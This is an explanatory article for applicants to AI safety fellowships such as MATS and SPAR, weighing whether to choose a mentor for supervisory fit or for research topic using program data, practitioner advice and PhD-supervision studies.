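# Choosing an AI safety fellowship mentor for fit rather than topic

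## What is the advice, and who gives it?

An AI safety fellowship is a programme of a few months in which a newcomer does research on reducing the risks of advanced AI under a mentor, usually a working researcher with a full-time job elsewhere. The mentor provides both a research topic and supervision, so applicants can't choose the two separately. A common piece of advice is to choose mainly on supervision, meaning how a mentor works, how much time they have and what feedback they give, and to worry less about how exciting the topic sounds. Applicants face this choice in two large programmes, MATS and SPAR.

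MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) is full-time and mostly in person, in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows in the cohort that starts in January 2027 will work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks and receive $1,600 a week plus housing and travel. The autumn 2026 cohort was a little shorter; MATS lists its dates as 28 September to 4 December. The programme has seven tracks, which are broad areas such as theory or policy and governance, and each track contains several streams. A stream is one or more mentors with a shared research agenda and the fellows who work with them. Applicants apply first to tracks, then to as many streams as they like within the tracks where they progress. If mentors from several streams want the same applicant, MATS compares the rankings on both sides and makes a single offer. MATS selects about 4–7% of applicants.

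A MATS mentor meets each fellow for at least an hour a week and exchanges messages in between, though the amount of support varies with the mentor and the project. Fellows also have a research manager, a staff member who helps with planning and obstacles. In a January 2026 post for applicants, MATS also listed productivity coaching, career advice and help with conference submissions among the research manager's duties, so a fellow with a distant mentor has other support. After the 12 weeks, fellows need their mentor's endorsement to get the extension, a further 6 to 12 months of funded research. About three quarters of fellows continue, so the choice of mentor often shapes a year or more of work.

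SPAR is remote and part-time. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, participants work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months and present their results at an online conference. Mentors give 2 to 10 hours a week, and SPAR typically looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late PhD student or a MATS fellow. Applicants apply to individual projects rather than to streams, and each mentor decides whom to take. SPAR announced about 130 projects for its spring 2026 round.

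### Three versions of the advice

The advice has three versions, and they are easy to run together:

- Mentoring style deserves weight alongside topic.
- A mentor's fame should count for little.
- Mentoring style should outrank topic.

A mentor's "style" here includes availability and feedback, and "fit" is how well that style matches what a particular fellow needs. An applicant can accept that style matters and fame doesn't, and still pick the stream with the most interesting research. Only the advice to choose fit over topic requires taking a less appealing topic to get a better-suited mentor.

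The easiest version of the advice to support is that a mentor's style deserves some weight. After a summer as a MATS fellow, Raymond Douglas listed the ways mentors differ in *Picking mentors for research programmes* (2023), and wrote that anyone picking a mentor is "effectively trading between these dimensions". Douglas includes expertise among those dimensions and does not say that supervision should take priority. MATS also describes its mentorship as intentionally varied: some mentors direct more than others, some meet fellows more often, and some focus on the framing of a project while others go into technical detail. But MATS does not advise anyone to choose on those grounds, and its separate tips on getting in cover research experience, technical skills and references.

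SPAR's *Advice for applying* makes the plainest statement about fame: "matching your skills and goals matters more than the mentor's profile." SPAR has a practical reason to spread applicants out, since well-known mentors and organisations usually attract more applications. In autumn 2025, its most popular project drew 249 applications and its least popular drew five. SPAR's idea of a match is also narrower than fit. It covers whether an applicant has the abilities a project requires, such as legal training or experience with a particular programming tool, but not whether the applicant and mentor would work well together.

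Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of neural networks, and has mentored about 50 people. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that the most prominent researchers are also the busiest, and that a more junior person, even someone who joined his team within the past six months, can often mentor a newcomer well. He was talking about whom to email out of the blue, so his advice applies only partly to fellowships, where a famous researcher who signs up as a MATS mentor has at least agreed to an hour a week. A commenter under Douglas's post wrote that applicants "probably overvalue connections and status", and should generally ignore any status that a mentor did not earn through outstanding research.

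In *Careers in Beneficial AI Research* (2020), Adam Gleave recommended that PhD applicants aim for top groups, partly because prestige still seemed to matter in faculty hiring.

### Who says that style should outrank topic?

The nearest thing to this claim is a piece of career advice by an AI safety researcher, Richard Ngo (2023), in *AGI safety career advice*. Ngo calls alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, "mentorship-constrained". People with little research experience, he writes, should make it their main priority to find the best mentor possible, for instance in a professor's lab or through an internship at an AI company. Since most of the best researchers and mentors do not work on alignment, the right one may be outside the field altogether. He adds a condition for PhDs. They take so long, and advanced AI may arrive so soon, that a student should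 make sure the supervisor would be excited about some alignment-relevant research. (For governance research his advice is nearly the opposite: begin with a topic.)

Ngo ranks a mentor's quality very highly, but quality is different from fit. A superb researcher who expects independence may suit one fellow and give another too little help. Elsewhere in the piece, Ngo thinks "personal fit" matters more than most other differences between safety jobs. He means what a person is good at and enjoys, which could equally be an argument for following one's favourite topic. His examples also involve a bigger sacrifice than a fellowship does. Mentors at MATS and SPAR already work on risks from AI or something close to it, so a fellow who compromises on topic only gives up one part of the field for another, though there are also fewer mentors to choose from.

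Two PhD students gave similar advice on a November 2021 panel, which appears in AI Safety Support's *AI safety applying to graduate studies*. Stephen Casper thought students could put too much weight on finding a supervisor who works explicitly on AI safety. He would generally choose a good advisor over one who works on safety if he couldn't have both, and he noted that a student can do safety work on the side. Lewis Hammond told undergraduates to "fairly strongly prioritise" good, important advisors over relevance to safety, because the likely aim of undergraduate research is a place on a competitive master's or PhD. His preference for "important" advisors is in some tension with the idea that fame should count for little. A third panellist, Rachel Freedman, did not rank these factors, and named good collaborators, a good advisor and relevant topics together.

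Gleave had made a related claim the year before. He told PhD applicants to give a programme's quality more weight than the chance to work on topics they considered important. He said quality depended largely on the other students and the range of professors, and he said little about how individual supervisors behave.

Few mentors, former fellows or career advisers say explicitly that fellowship applicants should put a mentor's style ahead of topic. Those who come closest are discussing degrees, internships and first jobs, and they praise a good mentor more than a suitable one. The programmes' own guidance leans towards topic. In explaining what a stream is, MATS describes applicants as choosing "based on research that interests them", and SPAR invites them to apply to projects they are "excited about". Neither phrase is a considered argument for putting topic first, but an applicant who followed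 this guidance would start from the research and consider the mentor afterwards.

Public listings encourage the same habit. In December 2026, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Pranjal Garg gathered the projects and mentor streams of four fellowships, including MATS and SPAR, and labelled each by research theme to see which work the field was backing. Listings show research themes, but it would be much harder to sort the same mentors by how quickly they answer messages.

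### What a mentor does, and why that might come first

When Nanda began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. He says a mentor can suggest research ideas at the start, so the fellow can practise carrying out a project without first mastering the hardest skill, coming up with ideas. The mentor then helps decide which experiments to run and presses the fellow to change course when a direction isn't working. Nanda considers that pressure one of the most valuable things he provides to his MATS fellows. A mentor also knows the earlier work and the standard comparisons that readers will expect, looks hard for mistakes in the fellow's results, notices gaps in the fellow's skills that the fellow hadn't seen, and helps with the writing. For some people, the main benefit is having somebody to report to. The mentor can also provide a reference afterwards, which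 is more useful if the mentor knows the people who are hiring.

On this account, mentors matter most for research taste, the judgment about which questions to pursue, how to test them and when to stop. Taste is slow to learn alone because a researcher may wait months to find out whether a choice was good. To get feedback sooner, Nanda suggests that fellows write down questions before each meeting and predict the mentor's answers, then compare their predictions with the actual answers and ask about any differences. A fellow who does this every week gets a dozen rounds of correction in the time one project takes.

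Much of that help would be useful on any topic, but a mentor's contacts, knowledge of the literature and ability to spot likely errors are specific to an area, and become less useful as the project moves away from it. Nanda's list is therefore a good reason to care about the mentor, but a weaker reason to treat the topic as interchangeable.

Ngo's first reason is that mentorship is scarce. Gleave warned in 2020 that internships at labs focused on beneficial AI often came with more limited mentorship because the field was new. Supply has grown a good deal since then, and by January 2026 MATS had supported over 500 researchers with more than 100 mentors. Demand has kept up, judging by MATS's acceptance rate, but the range of applications per SPAR project, from five to 249, suggests that the shortage is most severe around particular projects.

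Because places are scarce, there is a case for being flexible about topic. In autumn 2025, SPAR accepted 13% of the people who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to between six and ten. Keener people may apply to more projects and also be stronger applicants, so applying widely may not explain the whole gap, but someone who insists on a single topic has fewer chances. This argument is less useful to someone who already has two offers and must choose between them.

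Another reason is that research skills carry over from one topic to another. Ngo mentions implementing algorithms, debugging experiments and interpreting results, all of which a newcomer can practise by replicating published papers. Gleave told aspiring research engineers not to worry too much about whether a group's agenda matched their interests, since moving between teams is easy for people with some experience. Hammond, on the AI Safety Support panel, knew students who were building skills through PhDs in other AI research and planned to work on safety later. But Gleave called it contentious how well most machine learning research prepares someone for safety work. Moving between two topics within AI safety should be easier than moving in from outside, so the argument is somewhat stronger for fellowships than for the PhDs he had in mind.

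Some also suspect that beginners are bad at judging topics. Gleave observed that people very commonly change topics after seeing more of the field, so committing early gives up options. Ngo warns that most research directions fail, and names several that he thinks newcomers overrate. Nanda often sees novices grow confident in an idea before they can recognise a bad one. He also sees people learn about a line of work from older papers and take it up after the field has moved on. It is unclear which way beginners err. One commenter under Douglas's post thought that students overvalue hard, ambitious projects and undervalue easy ones that would teach them more, while a reply suggested that new graduate students at top computer science programmes make the opposite mistake.

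The same inexperience affects the choice of a mentor. Someone who cannot yet tell a promising question from a dead end may also struggle to tell an excellent researcher from an average one, and Nanda cautions that many mentors are not great researchers. This makes Ngo's advice to seek the best mentor possible harder to follow than advice about style, because a beginner can find out how often a mentor meets fellows without understanding the mentor's papers.

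## How do mentors differ, and how can an applicant find out?

Applicants can easily ask about meeting hours, but most other differences between mentors show up only once the work has started. Douglas wrote *Picking mentors for research programmes* to help applicants think about those differences beforehand. Its list of differences is based on one fellow's observations rather than a survey. But MATS has since described much of the same variation, and its call for applications for winter 2024–25 also mentioned whether mentors emphasise outputs or process.

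### What the fellow is there to do

Some mentors want a research engineer to implement their experiments, some want a research assistant to help develop an agenda, and some want a nearly independent researcher who can find good questions in the mentor's area. Douglas saw fellows falter at the start of the programme because they were waiting for direction from mentors who expected them to find their own, and who hadn't always made that clear. In a 12-week programme, waiting for instructions takes time that the project needs. Other fellows received a ready-made project and would have liked more say in it. Working on a ready-made project also gives a fellow little practice at choosing one.

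Douglas had the rough impression that the most junior mentors more often wanted collaborators. Senior mentors with developed agendas tended to want either people who would run experiments or people who could find their own things to work on.

MATS's stream descriptions for autumn 2026 cover a similar range. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors set the project's direction and leave fellows "significant tactical freedom" in carrying it out. A biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude to choose their project, offers strategic advice in two half-hour meetings a week, and warns, "I will not debug code." Someone who is still learning to program should take that warning seriously, even if the topic appeals to them.

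At SPAR, mentors propose projects and people apply to join them, so the mentor has largely settled the research question before a fellow arrives. SPAR also tells prospective mentors they will get help with their own research. The exchange is fair, but it suits someone who wants to practise carrying out a project better than someone who wants to practise choosing one.

### Time, distance and feedback

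Douglas judges a mentor's availability not only by scheduled meetings but also by how readily they read drafts, how fast they answer messages and how detailed their answers are. Some mentors in that cohort came to the office regularly, while others almost never did, even though they were in the Bay Area. Douglas's own mentor was on another continent, yet the team wasn't in the bottom quarter for mentoring time. The distance did make open-ended discussion harder, and it is tempting to hide a stalled project from a mentor who can't drop by the office and notice. Douglas's team treated its mentor as a boss who needed reports, and wished it had realised sooner that it could treat the mentor more as a collaborator.

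Mentors can differ widely in how much time they give a fellow. Suppose one mentor meets a fellow for 30 minutes a week and does nothing else, which comes to 6 hours over 12 weeks. A second mentor meets the fellow for an hour a week and also spends ten minutes each working day on written comments. Over the same 12 weeks, that comes to 12 hours of meetings and 10 hours of comments, a total of 22 hours and nearly four times as much.

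These totals don't show when help arrives or how good it is. A two-line comment on Tuesday can stop an experiment that would have run until Friday's meeting, but ten minutes of hasty comments every day could make a fellow change direction five times a week. They also omit help from research managers, other fellows and the mentor's colleagues. At the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that works on the theory of neural networks, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not uncommon. They also spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers there or learning about their work.

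Two of MATS's autumn 2026 biosecurity streams list a single weekly meeting of 30 to 60 minutes by default, despite the programme's one-hour minimum. One of them adds a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student who gives feedback about once a week. Mentors also divide their time among fellows. A SPAR mentor's weekly hours cover everyone on the project, so a mentor with four fellows and four hours has about an hour for each. At MATS in winter 2024–25, the typical fellow shared a mentor with two others.

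Douglas treats supportiveness and directness in feedback as separate qualities. Some mentors seldom praise anyone. Some fellows hardly notice, but those who need encouragement may be disheartened and take the lack of praise as a sign of failure. Directness means volunteering criticism. Douglas doubts that any mentor would refuse to give an opinion, but some wait until a fellow asks. A fellow who takes such a mentor's silence as approval may learn of a serious problem too late to fix it.

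Mentors' expectations vary too. Fellows in some streams stayed late into the evening more often, and some mentors expected more strongly that the work would lead to a publication, while others were much more casual. Someone who needs a paper for a PhD application could be frustrated in a relaxed stream, and someone with a family might be unable to sustain the hours in a demanding one.

Douglas also lists expertise, and advises applicants to judge for themselves how good a mentor's work is and which subjects the mentor can really help with. Mentors differ too in whether they have managed groups of researchers, and in their contacts, which matter most when a project needs specific help from senior people. The last difference is "weirdness", which Douglas doesn't try to define and which some fellows enjoy.

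Finally, mentors may differ in how well they maintain professional boundaries. Berkeley has a social scene around the programme, with parties, romances and old grievances, and some mentors belong to it. Douglas's impression was that some handle the overlap better than others. This is serious because a MATS fellow depends on the mentor's endorsement for the extension and may find it hard to object to anything.

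### Why mentoring skill varies

Programmes choose mentors mainly for their research. Douglas thought that MATS had picked its mentors far more for their research than for their mentoring, and MATS's later account of its process mostly supports this. According to MATS, 87 people applied to be mentors for winter 2024–25 and asked for about 223 fellows in total, but the programme expected to take 80. Twelve advisers from safety non-profits, AI companies, policy think-tanks and grantmakers scored the applicants from 1 to 10, focusing on those whose research they knew something about. MATS wanted to base its decisions on expert opinion of the research directions, but also to consider how well applicants mentored, using its own information and the advisers' knowledge.

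As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted mentor applicants who scored 7 or more, and added some who scored between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. It also accepted one late applicant who was very prominent in the field. Mentoring counted more directly for returning mentors, since ratings from research managers and past fellows helped decide how many fellows they got. A first-time mentor, though, could be accepted for their research agenda despite having little record of supervising anyone.

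Mentors vary widely in experience. Neel Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda* page. A mentor who commented under Douglas's post in 2023 had co-mentored two larger projects and helped about five people with smaller ones. That mentor argued that being junior had advantages too, such as a more collaborative atmosphere and time for jobs like reviewing code, which senior mentors might be too busy to do. Some mentors are also still learning to supervise. In its retrospective on winter 2023–24, MATS listed better mentoring skills among the benefits that mentors get from the programme.

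### Two MATS streams compared

Team Shard, which Alex Turner and Alex Cloud run, gives fellows a long time to look for a project. By one fellow's account of the January to March 2026 cohort, they spent about five of the 12 weeks exploring ideas, including their own, and running small experiments to test them. Most other streams seemed to spend two weeks at most on this. The week centered on a Thursday meeting of just under an hour, where the fellow and a teammate presented their experiments, discussed the results and planned the next week with the mentors. The feedback was precise, and sometimes showed that a full day's work could not have worked. The mentors were often busy between meetings, so it helped to answer their messages quickly.

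The Anthropic stream gets people onto projects sooner. According to MATS's *Anthropic* page, eleven researchers at the AI company share one application, and all of them consider every applicant. Mentors pitch projects at the start of the programme, and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows try projects out for about a week before submitting their preferences. From the second week each fellow has a project, and whoever pitched it becomes the primary mentor, who makes the main decisions and is the first person fellows ask for advice. Other mentors may join as co-mentors. The whole project group meets weekly, and on some projects the fellows also meet daily without the mentors.

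Someone who wants to learn how to find a research question would probably get more from Team Shard, but would have only seven weeks left to answer it. Someone who would rather be running experiments by the second week is better off in the Anthropic stream, whose mentors want people who can run many experiments quickly. But applicants to the Anthropic stream can't choose a mentor in advance. Fellows choose a project and mentor together in the first week, so a fellow who cares about mentoring style has to watch how the mentors behave during the trials.

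### Ways to find out

Former fellows are the best source, in Douglas's view, and most would probably reply to a short personal message with specific questions. "Is she a good mentor?" is not very specific. These would bring out more:

- Who chose your project, and how long did it take?
- What happened when you sent a message or a draft in the middle of the week?
- How did you find out when your work was going badly?
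- What sort of fellow would not enjoy this stream?

Mentors can answer such questions too. The junior mentor who commented on Douglas's post gave a frank description without being asked, and warned that people who wanted to develop their own ideas from scratch should probably look elsewhere. Another commenter guessed that many mentors don't volunteer this kind of information but will share it if asked, especially once they have decided they want the applicant. The junior mentor would still trust former fellows more on subjective points.

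MATS stream pages also have a "Mentorship style" field, which is a good place to start, but the entry can be short and may not match what the mentors write elsewhere. MATS's *Team Shard* page lists "High-touch (+2 hours of weekly 1:1s)". Turner and Cloud's advertisement for summer 2026, *Team Shard*, offered about 45 minutes a week with each of them, an hour and a half in total, plus a team lunch. Turner's own website offers 45 minutes with Turner and only "sporadic meetings" with Cloud. The arrangement may have changed over time, but the difference is large for someone who hopes to work mainly with Cloud, and one email could clear it up.

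Testimonials need some care because the mentors choose them. One on the Team Shard page praises Turner for a "stress-free environment", whereas the fellow from early 2026 remembered steady encouragement to be faster and more ambitious. Both could be accurate, since people can experience the same mentor differently. Applicants can still use the testimonials to find people to write to.

A mentor's posts and comments give some sense of how they deal with people. Papers help less, and may not even reflect what the mentor works on now. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, about the summer 2024 round, reports that some mentors' current interests had nothing to do with their published work. Interviews in that round usually lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and some mentors asked no questions and used the time to answer the applicant's. Such an interview is an excellent chance to ask about supervision, but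 applicants can easily waste it trying to show how many of the mentor's papers they have read.

### How much choice do applicants have?

An applicant may already have committed to a ranking by the time an interview comes. In the process that MATS describes for the cohort starting in January 2027, applicants rank streams first, and mentors then review the applicants, often with interviews and work tests. It therefore helps to ask any questions that might change the ranking before submitting it.

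Applicants may have little time to find out about mentors later. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* describes an applicant for autumn 2026 who had about a week to take two tests and apply to streams. They applied to nine, writing about 4,500 words and spending 20 to 25 hours on the answers alone. Eight streams turned them down. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, interviewed them for 25 minutes, made an offer and wanted a reply within a few days. It was one of their top choices, but they never had two mentors to compare. They now recommend applying to three to five streams, which would also leave more time to find out about each one. The summer 2024 applicant had 12 interviews and five acceptances, but later learned that this was unusual.

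MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis dated 10 May 2026, gives figures for a whole cohort. It covers the selection of fellows for summer 2026, the first round in which MATS reviewed applications centrally. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, only 189 of 2,203 applicants appeared on any stream's ranking and 126 received offers, so the rest never had to choose a mentor.

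According to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, 66 of the 108 people who accepted offers joined one of their top three streams, including 40 who joined their first choice. Another 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower, and the remaining 18 joined one that wasn't on their list, often because they hadn't submitted a list. So an applicant's ranking matters, but it would be unwise to research only the first choice. These figures don't include people's reasons for their rankings, and many may have picked their first choice for its topic.

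Nanda's stream lets both sides try each other out. For summer 2026, MATS (2025) announced a five-week online phase for about 32 people, of whom about eight would go on to the 12-week programme. Participants get far better evidence about a mentor than they would from a paragraph on a website, though most of them don't get a place in the main programme.

Some SPAR projects draw far more applications than others, so how much choice an applicant has depends heavily on which projects they consider. A mentor may also take nobody. SPAR marks the less competitive projects with a "Fewer applications" badge, which helps applicants who are flexible about topic, unless the badge draws many more applicants to those projects.

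## Does good mentoring matter more than the topic?

No known study compares fellows or PhD students who chose a mentor for fit with those who chose for topic. The available evidence comes from MATS's surveys of its fellows, its analysis of how mentors rate them, and academic surveys of PhD students. It gives good reason to care about mentoring, especially a mentor's time, but the evidence is mixed on whether mentoring matters more than topic.

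### What MATS fellows valued

In winter 2023–24, 63 fellows worked with MATS mentors for ten weeks. According to MATS, they rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38% called it the most valuable part of the programme. Half of the others named their peers, and about a quarter of respondents didn't call any part the most valuable. The previous cohort rated their mentors 8.0 on average, and 61% of those fellows told MATS that at least half the programme's value came from their mentor.

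MATS also published comments from fellows at each level of satisfaction. One fellow who got little or no value from mentorship thought the mentor was brilliant and encouraging, but the mentor knew the project only in outline. Another had a remote mentor, and by the last few weeks they met for just 20 to 30 minutes a week. The fellow spent most of that time giving updates and got almost no help by message between meetings. A third had a mentor who wanted code and no questions about the bigger picture, and the fellow "didn't realise this soon enough".

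Among the fellows who called mentorship the most valuable part, one had a mentor who read their updates every day, answered questions, and sent new ideas several times a week. Another had a mentor who was well organised and replied quickly. Availability and clear expectations, both of which Douglas had told applicants to look into, seem to explain much of the gap between the best and worst experiences.

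But fellows also praised their mentors' research judgment. One said their mentor's advice on research directions was consistently good, and that they would have done far less valuable work alone. Another wished their mentor had more time, but found the time she did give extremely valuable.

These ratings can't show that mentoring matters more than topic, because MATS asked fellows about mentorship, research management, seminars, the office and other parts of the programme, but didn't ask them to rate their topic. Fellows who loved their research question may well have credited the mentor who suggested it.

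Alumni later gave similar answers. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS or a significant portion of its value, and 82% said the same about their peers. The mentors who provided less value generally had very little time or less mentoring experience, while the most valuable ones had more of both and included several safety researchers at leading AI companies. This is some reason to be cautious about the advice to seek out junior mentors, though a junior researcher may have supervised more people than a famous one.

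A survey in the third quarter of 2025 asked alumni how MATS had helped them. Of 123 respondents, 32 cited increased research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor, and 13 one-to-one support from staff. Skill was the most common single answer, but MATS concluded that alumni named it less often than connections and credentials. That is true only if the answers about résumés, connections and references are added together. MATS warns that the sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni.

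That 21 people cited a reference is a small point in favour of well-known mentors, whose names may carry more weight with employers. But a mentor has to pay attention to a fellow's work to write a detailed reference, and the survey can't separate the effect of that attention from the effect of the mentor's name.

### Help from peers and research managers

Fellows rated their peers highly and meet much the same cohort whichever stream they join, so the choice of mentor matters a little less. Peers can also make up for a distant mentor. The fellow whose mentor knew the project only in outline said they still got enough mentorship from another fellow, their research manager and conversations around the office.

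Most fellows need some help of this kind. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow communicated with their mentor for two hours a week. The average was three, so some fellows got much more than most. MATS explained that it introduced staff support because mentors often have only about one or two hours a week to discuss the technical side of fellows' research with them.

Of the 56 fellows who completed the final survey that winter, 92% had met a research manager at least once. The median fellow estimated that their research manager's help let them accomplish 10% more and gave them ten extra productive hours over the programme, or about one a week. The 10% is a rough guess, because people are not very good at estimating their own productivity. Only 7% thought that their mentor would probably or certainly have provided better support in the same amount of time.

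Research managers also help fellows who are reluctant to tell their mentor that they're struggling. Even a kind and attentive mentor can't fully remove that reluctance, because mentors evaluate fellows for the extension and sometimes for outside funders. It may be easier to tell a research manager that an experiment has been stuck for two weeks.

What fellows tell a research manager may still reach the mentor. When MATS first tried the role, the research manager sent mentors a weekly report on each fellow, and one mentor said the notes gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. Another mentor liked having a way to catch anything the fellow didn't say directly. MATS had said that staff would share such information with the fellow's consent, but it is sensible for a fellow to ask at the first meeting what the mentor will hear.

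A research manager can do a lot for someone whose mentor is disorganised or slow to set goals, but is less likely to notice that an experiment is badly designed. Among mentors who worked with a research manager, 40% suggested their manager could have more research experience. One experienced fellow who worked alone found the meetings of little use beyond help with a required research plan.

### Does fit explain how well fellows perform?

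MATS's 2026 analysis of its selection process suggests that good mentoring matters more than the topic. MATS examined whether it could predict mentors' ratings of fellows from information it had when the fellows applied, such as their education, coding test scores and, in later cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities like research independence. Mentors rated each fellow's skill in the field, execution of research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, and MATS averaged these ratings into one score.

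MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application data explained 8% of the variance in mentors' evaluation scores in the seventh cohort, 34% in the eighth and 26% in the ninth, where 100% would mean predicting every score exactly. MATS summarises these results as less than 25%, although two of the three figures are higher. It attributes much of fellows' performance to what happens after they apply, giving "mentor fit, project, etc." as examples.

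Even if this is right, it doesn't favour fit over topic, because a fellow's project is largely a matter of topic. MATS measured neither fit nor topic. The unexplained part contains everything the application data missed, including abilities that don't show up in an application, luck with experiments, and error in the ratings.

The share of the variation that application data leave unexplained is a poor measure of how much fit matters, as the jump from 8% to 34% shows. MATS added reviewers' scores to its data from the eighth cohort, and better data leave less unexplained even if fit matters as much as before. The samples were also small, at 55 to 67 fellows, and included only admitted applicants. Application data probably look less useful among them than they would if MATS could also see how rejected applicants would have done.

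The mentors' ratings are open to doubt. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor, overall quality, accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores. MATS calls this a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a fellow influences each score, though some fellows may simply be good at everything. MATS also had reviewers grade the research plans that fellows wrote during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that those grades had correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with the mentors' ratings in the three cohorts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. These correlations do little to confirm that the ratings are accurate, though the grades may measure something different from what mentors value.

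Mentors' ratings are an especially awkward way to study fit, because the mentor is one of the two people being matched. A mentor may give a higher score to a fellow who is easy to work with, even if the fellow's research is no better.

### Evidence from PhD students

Researchers have studied PhD supervision in more depth, mostly by asking students how satisfied they are. Neale-McFall and Ward (2015), in *Factors Contributing to Counselor Education Doctoral Students’ Satisfaction with Their Dissertation Chairperson*, come closest to comparing choosing a supervisor by fit with choosing one by topic. They analysed answers from 103 doctoral students and recent graduates in counselling who had chosen their own main supervisor. They sorted the reasons for the choice into four groups and tested how well each predicted satisfaction with the supervisor.

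Only the reasons grouped as collaborative style made a clear difference to satisfaction. These were a similar work ethic, a matching personality, earlier experience of the supervisor as a teacher, and the supervisor's willingness to take the student on. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on these reasons were about 0.45 standard deviations more satisfied, with the other reasons held constant. The figure was 0.06 for reasons related to research and methods and 0.08 for the supervisor's success and reputation, neither distinguishable from zero.

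This is the best support for putting fit first, but it has serious weaknesses. The students were looking back, and those who got on well with a supervisor may remember choosing them for their personality even if they didn't. The research group also mixed having a similar topic with other reasons, such as the chance to use existing data. Finally, students' satisfaction with a supervisor probably depends on how the supervisor treats them, so a better-matched topic might lead to a better dissertation without making the student like the supervisor any more.

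Neale-McFall and Ward also asked how the supervisors had behaved. Behaviour explained 72% of the variance in satisfaction, while the reasons for choosing a supervisor explained 25%. The behaviours that mattered included giving structure and effective feedback, discussing expectations in advance, and being patient and easy to be around. Once they took behaviour into account, choosing a supervisor for collaborative style made no separate difference. An applicant would therefore do better to find out how a mentor behaves than to rely on a feeling that the two of them would get on.

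A larger study gives more support for the importance of topic. Seeber and Horta (2021), in *No road is long with good company*, surveyed 971 full-time PhD students at two universities in Hong Kong and South Korea, who rated their professional relationship with their supervisor from 1 to 7. Compared with students who met their supervisor every day, those who met every two weeks scored 0.39 points lower, those who met monthly 0.45 lower, and those who met once a semester 1.30 lower. Students who met weekly did not score significantly lower than those who met daily.

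Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how similar their research interests were to those of the supervisor they chose. Each extra point was associated with a professional relationship score about 0.25 points higher. A student who answered 7 would therefore score the relationship about 0.75 points higher than one who answered 4, a bigger difference than between daily and monthly meetings. Seeber and Horta call meeting frequency the most important predictor of satisfaction, but the largest gap comes from the 20 students who met their supervisor once a semester. No MATS mentor should meet fellows that rarely. Among mentors who all meet their fellows weekly, these results give more reason to look at shared interests than to count extra meetings.

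A Dutch study also found that both mentoring and topic matter. Van Rooij, Fokkens-Bruinsma and Jansen (2019), in *Factors that influence PhD candidates’ success*, surveyed 839 PhD candidates at one university. Candidates were more satisfied, and less inclined to quit, if they had a good relationship with their supervisor and if their project was close to the supervisor's own research. PhD students give each other similar advice. Jabre, Bannon and colleagues (2021), in *Ten simple rules for choosing a PhD supervisor*, begin with shared research interests. Their fifth rule covers compatible working styles, and in it they warn that shared interests don't guarantee a good working relationship. They were writing from their own experience and don't say that the rules are in order of importance.

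*Determinants of PhD student satisfaction* (Dericks, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 409 PhD students in 20 countries about how caring, encouraging and supportive their supervisors were, and how intelligent, knowledgeable and scholarly. Supportiveness was the strongest predictor of satisfaction with the PhD. The supervisor's academic qualities had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for the department and the student's peers. Some of the link with supportiveness could run the other way, since satisfied students may rate their supervisors more favorably. The study also didn't ask about topic, so it is better evidence against choosing a mentor for their intellect than against choosing one for their research area.

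Peers had no independent effect in that study, but MATS alumni valued their peers even more than their mentors. Dericks and colleagues suspected that PhD students work too separately for peers to matter much, and suggested that cohort-based programmes might be different. MATS is cohort-based, and its fellows often live and work in the same buildings.

### How far does a PhD resemble a fellowship?

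The biggest difference between a PhD and a fellowship is time. At the Finnish university studied in *Doctoral supervisors’ and supervisees’ perceptions on supervisory support and frequency of supervision* (2023), a PhD takes five to six years on average, and each candidate has at least two supervisors. A student who meets a supervisor every two weeks for five years will have about 130 meetings. A fellow on the same schedule would have six in a 12-week programme, and could lose two weeks, a sixth of the programme, waiting for an answer. An unavailable mentor is therefore probably a more urgent problem in a fellowship. A dull topic is easier to put up with for 12 weeks than for five years, although the extension can turn 12 weeks into more than a year.

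The Finnish study also found that supervisors reported giving slightly more supervision than candidates reported receiving. If mentors also overestimate, applicants should trust former fellows a little more than the mentor about how many hours the mentor gives.

Topic also means something different in a fellowship. Van Rooij and colleagues looked at how close a student's project was to the supervisor's research, but a fellow usually works on a project the mentor proposed, so it is already close to the mentor's research. Seeber and Horta's question about shared interests is closer to an applicant's decision, because someone who accepted a less appealing stream to get a better mentor would probably score low on it.

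MATS could test this more directly, since it already collects applicants' rankings of streams and mentors' ratings of fellows. Before applicants know the outcome of their applications, it could ask them how much the topic and the mentor's way of working each influenced their ranking of each stream. People outside the stream could then judge the finished research, so that the test's result wouldn't depend on how much the mentor and fellow had enjoyed working together.

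## When should topic come first?

The best reason to choose by topic is to specialize by building skill, knowledge and a record in one research area. Specialists may find it easier to win a fellowship place and to get a job afterwards, and in some kinds of research hardly anyone else succeeds. How much this matters to an applicant depends largely on whether they already have a research area.

### Getting in

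Applicants whose past work is close to a stream's research have a better chance of joining it. MATS says its strongest candidates have research experience or skills relevant to the stream they choose, and it built this preference into its scoring for summer 2026. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* gives the formula for the empirical track, where fellows run experiments on AI models. Research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS multiplied the research part by 1.0 if an applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they applied to, by 0.85 if adjacent and by 0.60 if distant. Someone with full marks on everything would score 100 with directly relevant experience, 92.5 with adjacent and 80 with distant. Only about the top 600 applicants went on to the stage where mentors reviewed them.

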